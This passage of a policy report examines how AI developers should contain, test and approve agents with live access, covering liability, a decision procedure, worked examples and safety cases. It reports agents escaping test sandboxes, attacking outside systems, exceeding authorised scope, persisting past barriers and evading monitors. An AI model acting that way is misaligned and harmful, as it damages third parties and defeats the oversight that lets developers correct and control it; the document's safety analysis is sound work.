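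Strict liability is useful only if the tester can pay, so a regulator might also require insurance. In 2014 California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars to show they could cover $5 million in damages. An insurer could charge more for riskier connections and refuse to cover an environment that nobody had checked.

But a $5 million limit would cover little of the risk in the earlier example of 100,000 runs. The developer expected 2.5 harmful crossings, most of which cost $100,000, but one in a thousand cost $1 billion. If the insurer pays no more than $5 million for any crossing, its expected payment is:

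*2.5 × (0.999 × $100,000 + 0.001 × $5 million) ≈ $262,000*

The expected harm is about $2.75 million, so the insurance covers less than 10 per cent of it. Raising the coverage limit would help, but insurers have little experience with such rare losses on which to base a price. This is another reason to prevent the worst actions instead of relying on compensation afterwards.

A compensation fund would help people with small losses more. Testers could pay into it based on how many runs they make and how much access they grant. A maintainer who lost an afternoon could claim a fixed amount without hiring a lawyer or proving which company's agent was responsible. Singh reports that OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, so the fund might have many claimants.

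### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection by default | Most harm to outsiders, if testers verify it | Preparation time and some realism | Agents that need real websites |
| Access with a stated reason | Connections that testers keep out of habit | A little paperwork | Poor reasons that nobody challenges |
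| Limits based on capability and safeguards | Old permissions carried over to stronger models | Repeated tests of each model and barrier | How to rate a model before testing it |
| Independent approval | Decisions made only by people who want the results | Delay and scarce experts' time | Faults that appear after approval |
| Liability, insurance and compensation | Little directly, but carelessness becomes expensive | Premiums and claims | Unnoticed harm, and harm that money can't repair |

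The proposals work best together. Systems are disconnected by default, exceptions are allowed for a stated reason, and the model's capability and safeguards determine who may grant them. Financial liability covers some of what still goes wrong.

### A decision procedure

The tester can answer seven questions before each new kind of test. The table separates what can be settled with evidence from what requires judgment.

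| Question | What evidence can settle | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the task need? | Which files and sites an agent uses in a closed trial | Whether the result is worth having |
| 2. Will a substitute do? | How scores compare when a task exists in closed and live forms | How much realism to give up |
| 3. Who could be affected? | What each reachable service lets a visitor do | How far to trace indirect effects |
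| 4. Which actions cannot be undone? | Whether a service allows refunds, cancellations or complete deletion | Which harms to rule out whatever the benefit |
| 5. Who approves? | Who gains from the test going ahead | How independent the approver must be |
| 6. What stops the run? | How many planted events the monitor catches, and how fast the shutdown works | How much suspicion is enough to stop |
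| 7. Who is told? | Whether emergency contacts answer | How certain to be before giving notice |

If a substitute for live access will do, the tester keeps the connection closed but still answers the remaining questions, because a fault could open the connection. The live test shouldn't go ahead if the agent could do something irreversible that the tester can't block. The tester should answer the questions again whenever the model, the safeguards or the environment changes.

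The evidence is weakest on who should approve a test. None of the testers in the 2026 cases reported that an outside body had approved the test, so those cases can't show how much outside approval would have helped. The argument for outside approval rests mostly on conflicts of interest and on experience in other fields.

### A security exercise that needs downloads

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model, with its hacking filters off, can break into a simulated company network. The model will need to install software.

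To find out what the task needs, the evaluator first runs an older model in a sealed version of the exercise and records every package it requests. If the older model requests 60, the new model probably needs those 60 packages and a few others, not internet access.

The evaluator can replace live access to packages with a store inside the sealed environment. Unlike OpenAI's proxy, this store can't fetch anything from outside. If the agent asks for a missing package, a person can add it before the next run. The evaluator should record the first run as incomplete, because a model that lacked a tool may still be able to do the task. A real attacker wouldn't have to wait for the package, but this loss of realism seems acceptable.

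If the test environment stays sealed, nobody outside it is affected. If the seal fails, the agent may look for the test's fictional company on the real internet, as a model did in the Irregular test that OpenAI disclosed. The evaluator can register the fictional company's domain and point it at its own server, so that an agent that got out and looked up the name would reach the evaluator, and the server could raise an alarm.

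The agent could take irreversible actions, such as publishing harmful code or copying private data, only if it escaped containment. The evaluator also removes every real password and key from the machines as a precaution.

A senior person outside the evaluation team can approve the sealed test. If the team later asks for an open connection, an independent panel should decide, and the team should have to show what the sealed test failed to measure.

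Before starting, the evaluator checks that the task has a solution and that a request from inside the sandbox can't reach an outside server. If there is any later sign of outside contact, every run in that environment stops automatically, because the same fault probably affects them all. Nobody restarts the runs until the repaired barrier has withstood a new test attack.

The evaluator keeps tested emergency contacts for the main code and package sites. If an agent gets out of the test environment, the evaluator tells the owner of any system the agent reached, the environment's supplier and the supplier's other customers.

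Most of these answers depend on evidence that the evaluator can collect in advance. The main judgement is that making a test more realistic doesn't justify putting strangers at risk.

### A booking agent that needs real websites

Suppose a company has nearly finished an agent that books restaurant tables and hotel rooms. The company wants to know whether the agent can handle real websites, where pages change, rooms sell out and payments sometimes fail partway through.

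The agent's task requires current pages and realistic forms. The agent doesn't need to visit every site, write to strangers or open new accounts, so the company limits it to 50 named booking sites and gives it accounts created for the test. The company also excludes any site whose owner objects to AI agents.

The company first tests the agent on copied forms and fixes the mistakes it finds. It then asks a few hotels and restaurants to accept test bookings. These substitutes for live access cover most of the task, but they can't show how the agent handles an unexpected change on a site whose owner isn't taking part, so there is a good case for some live access.

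Limits on live access should take into account who the test could affect. A false booking could leave a restaurant table empty and prevent another customer from reserving it. Staff might spend time answering the agent's questions. If the agent entered the wrong person's details, that person could receive messages or a bill.

**Irreversible actions.** The restaurant can't get back an evening's trade, and nobody can reliably recall personal information once the agent has sent it. The company therefore lets the agent read live pages and fill in forms, but a separate program holds every submission until a person approves it. Telling the agent to stop before the last click wouldn't be enough, as Claude Haiku 4.5's premature submissions showed. The program also has to catch sites that send information as the user types.

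Suppose a company tests a booking agent in 2,000 runs and holds each submission for review. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 33 hours. Most of the bookings don't need to go through, because the company can check the details on the completed form. It might complete 20, all with businesses that have agreed or for trips its employees will actually take.

Someone outside the product team can approve this test if the product's filters stay on and the submission control has passed its own checks. If the company wants the agent to message strangers or spend money without approval, someone outside the company should decide whether to allow it.

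The run ends if the agent leaves the named sites, uses an account it wasn't given, exceeds its spending limit or gets a submission past the control. The company plants a few wrong bookings among the held forms to check that reviewers are still paying attention. If reviewers approve several of them, the company should pause live runs until it gives each reviewer fewer forms or improves the control.

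If an unwanted booking gets through, the company contacts the hotel or restaurant the same day, cancels the booking and pays for any loss. It also tells the booking site and anyone whose details the agent used. The company should contact the hotel or restaurant even if the cancellation was free, because staff may already have turned another customer away.

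## What should a containment failure mean for release?

After a containment failure, a developer should find out what failed before giving the model wider access. A fault in the test environment is a reason to repair the environment. The agent's actions once it had a way out are evidence about the model and should count in the release decision. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, for example, was a set-up mistake, but Mythos 5 used it to publish a malicious package. That behavior matters for release because many customers' agents have an internet connection from the start.

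### Why a test may overstate the danger

The agents in the 2026 tests ran without much of what surrounds a released model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark its agents had been taking. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

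The tasks were also unusual. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Ordinary requests, such as tidying a spreadsheet, rarely put an agent under that kind of pressure.

In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because at least two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusion.

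### Why use may still produce more failures

Customers also give agents live access and hard tasks. They often hand over their own accounts and passwords, so an agent can do damage without breaking into anything.

Tests can miss failures that appear in ordinary work. In 2026 OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a model designed to work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying to get past it.

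Even a weak tendency can cause many failures if enough people use the model:

*expected crossings in use = number of runs × share of runs that tempt the agent × chance of an attempt in such a run × chance that nothing stops it*

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time in simulations built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Suppose the rate for the released product is a hundred times lower, at 0.56 per cent, customers run the agent 10 million times a month, and one run in 1,000 is as tempting as the test. The product would then make 56 attempts a month, the same number expected from 100 runs of the original test. If monitoring blocked nine in ten, five or six a month would still get through.

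The share of tempting runs is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one run in 100,000 were that tempting, the product would make about one attempt every two months. A developer that has had a containment failure should therefore look through samples of real use for tasks like the one that went wrong.

### Predicting behaviour before release

OpenAI has a method called Deployment Simulation for estimating how a model will behave after launch. AI Brief (2026) reports that the company analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations and that the predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the method predicts 10 cases of a behaviour in 100,000 conversations, the true number might typically be between 7 and 15, but half the predictions were further off than that.

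Rare behaviour is much harder to predict. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Even if Astra had received no flags, 54,000 runs would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, 10 million runs would include more than 550 failures.

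Test results also depend on the choice of scenario. Astra made no attempts in the simulations where GPT-5.6 Sol made them 56 per cent of the time, but in AISI's simulations Astra attempted more unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the scenarios differed. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A developer that repairs a model after an incident should test it in situations unlike that incident, preferably ones designed by someone else.

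### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted models or paused work during the year. The table covers training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

| Decision | Trigger | Limit | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, before 20 July | Unwanted actions during internal use | Staff lost access | New tests and monitoring; OpenAI then restored limited access |
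| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two-week pause for the latest models meant for release; longer for the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place; largest run restarted on 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra's release in September | A "Critical" rating for hacking ability | Advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers | Wider access for defenders to follow, with no stated test result required first |
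| OpenAI's September pause | An agent in training reached the internet | Halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | Extra safeguards; training restarted on 1 October without live internet access |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Its July incidents | No outside cyber tests and less high-risk training for several weeks | For outside tests, a monitor that blocks actions, and checks of each configuration |

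OpenAI tested the repairs to its long-horizon model by replaying situations where it had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed low in severity. The company published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Its monitors had not been running on the evaluation that led to the attack, so OpenAI had improved monitoring where one failure occurred but left a gap elsewhere. After a failure, a developer should check testing, training and internal use for the same weakness.

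OpenAI limited Astra mainly because of what the model could do. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), although the attack had made them more urgent.

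Some of the conditions for lifting these limits were too vague for outsiders to check. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said its largest training run would wait while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but gave no threshold. When the run restarted ten days later, nobody outside the company could judge whether the evidence was good enough. On 20 September an agent in training reached the internet through what TechCentral.ie describes as a misconfigured server, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted the large run too soon.

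A precise condition can also be wrong, because the next failure may not resemble the last. A developer would still do better to write one down before the results arrive. Otherwise, under pressure to release, it can decide afterwards that whatever it found was sufficient. OpenAI has a commercial reason to widen access to Astra's cyber functions because, according to Fortune (2026), it considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue.

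### Which limit suits which failure?

Withholding a model makes sense if it exceeds its instructions in ordinary work and no narrower limit reliably stops it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer could reasonably release such a model if its rate of out-of-scope actions in new tests fell below a low threshold set beforehand. But withholding a model from the public doesn't make the developer's own use of it safe, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

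Restricting access to selected users mainly addresses misuse. A criminal is less likely to get Astra's advanced cyber functions if OpenAI chooses who receives them. The restriction does much less to stop the agent from attacking someone without being asked. Security professionals may see more of these failures, because they give the agent difficult hacking tasks and need it to refuse less often. Those conditions are closer to the tests that went wrong. Security professionals therefore need strong containment even if the developer trusts them.

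Removing tools can prevent failures that depend on those tools. An agent that cannot publish software cannot repeat what Mythos 5 did on PyPI, whatever it concludes about its situation. After a containment failure, removing tools is probably the most dependable way to keep a model in use while the developer investigates, but customers lose functions they may have bought the agent for.

Human approval suits actions that are infrequent and hard to undo, such as publishing code or sending money. It is less effective for a long series of small steps. OpenAI found that its long-horizon model could take actions that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved, so it built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it.

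Closer monitoring is most useful for failures that nobody has thought to forbid. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both internally and in the released product. It estimates that internal monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. For the most serious internal alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is quick for a person, but might still have been too slow to stop Mythos 5's malicious package from spreading.

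In the released product, a monitor can pause a task when it detects possible unauthorised behaviour by Astra. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the agent continues, but if software connects to Astra directly, the task stops. Asking the user is reasonable if the danger is to the user's own files. But a user who wants the task finished is a poor judge of risks to other people, so the developer should not let the user alone approve actions that could harm them.

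Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. This is a reason not to let monitoring replace limits on tools, but it is not evidence that Astra hides its behaviour from customers, because Astra was following the testers' instructions.

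### What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train as well as to release.

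For the booking agent described earlier, the company might claim that the agent will not make a booking without approval. To support this, it would have to show that every submission passes through the control, which it could test by trying to bypass the control, and that the reviewers notice when something is wrong, which it could test by measuring how often they catch planted mistakes. The company would also state its assumptions, perhaps that the booking sites won't start sending information before the user clicks.

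A safety case is more demanding than publishing good test results, because the developer has to explain why those results are enough. It also makes a later failure easier to interpret. If an agent gets out of a sandbox, the developer can look up every safety case that relied on that sandbox, including those for other models. If an agent with an open connection attacks a stranger, the argument based on the sandbox may still hold, but the developer can no longer assume that the model will respect limits on its own.

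A developer can defend releasing a weak model by showing that it cannot carry out a serious attack. OpenAI cannot make that argument for Astra after rating its hacking ability as Critical. The case for releasing Astra has to rest on the controls around the model and on evidence that it will not misuse its ability.

### Should training wait for a safety case?

If OpenAI had needed a safety case before resuming frontier training in August, it would have had to write down a claim such as "no agent in training can reach the internet", with evidence about each connection that could make the claim false. A reviewer might then have found the faulty setting behind the September incident, but might also have missed it, especially if someone introduced the fault after the review.

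A safety case is harder to write for a model in training because the model keeps changing, and the developer cannot test abilities the model does not yet have. The case should therefore rely mostly on containment and monitoring. It should cover a limited period of training and expire if the model reaches a new level of capability or crosses a boundary.

A serious objection to tying training or release to containment failures is that if each failure found leads to a delay, developers have a reason to stop looking. Requiring a safety case partly solves this because the developer has to provide evidence of safety even if it knows of no failures. A company that had never searched its old transcripts would have a gap in its argument, and the reviewer must be willing to refuse approval because of it.

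### Who checks the argument?

The developer has to write most of the safety case because it knows the system best, but somebody else should decide whether the case is good enough. In Britain, an offshore oil platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts the operator's safety case. The government introduced this rule after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

A system can have a safety case and still be unsafe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record must be safe. AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming that a system with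 a long record of clean runs must be safe.

Outsiders have examined OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI did not need their approval to restart training. Training had been running again for three weeks when METR and Redwood Research announced the vulnerabilities they had found. If the restart had depended on their approval, OpenAI might have had to fix those vulnerabilities first.

The reviewer, which could be a government body such as AISI, would need access to the test environments and logs, enough time to try to disprove the main claims, and the power to keep a model offline. If a model crosses a boundary, the developer should return the case to the reviewer before restarting the work or giving more people access.
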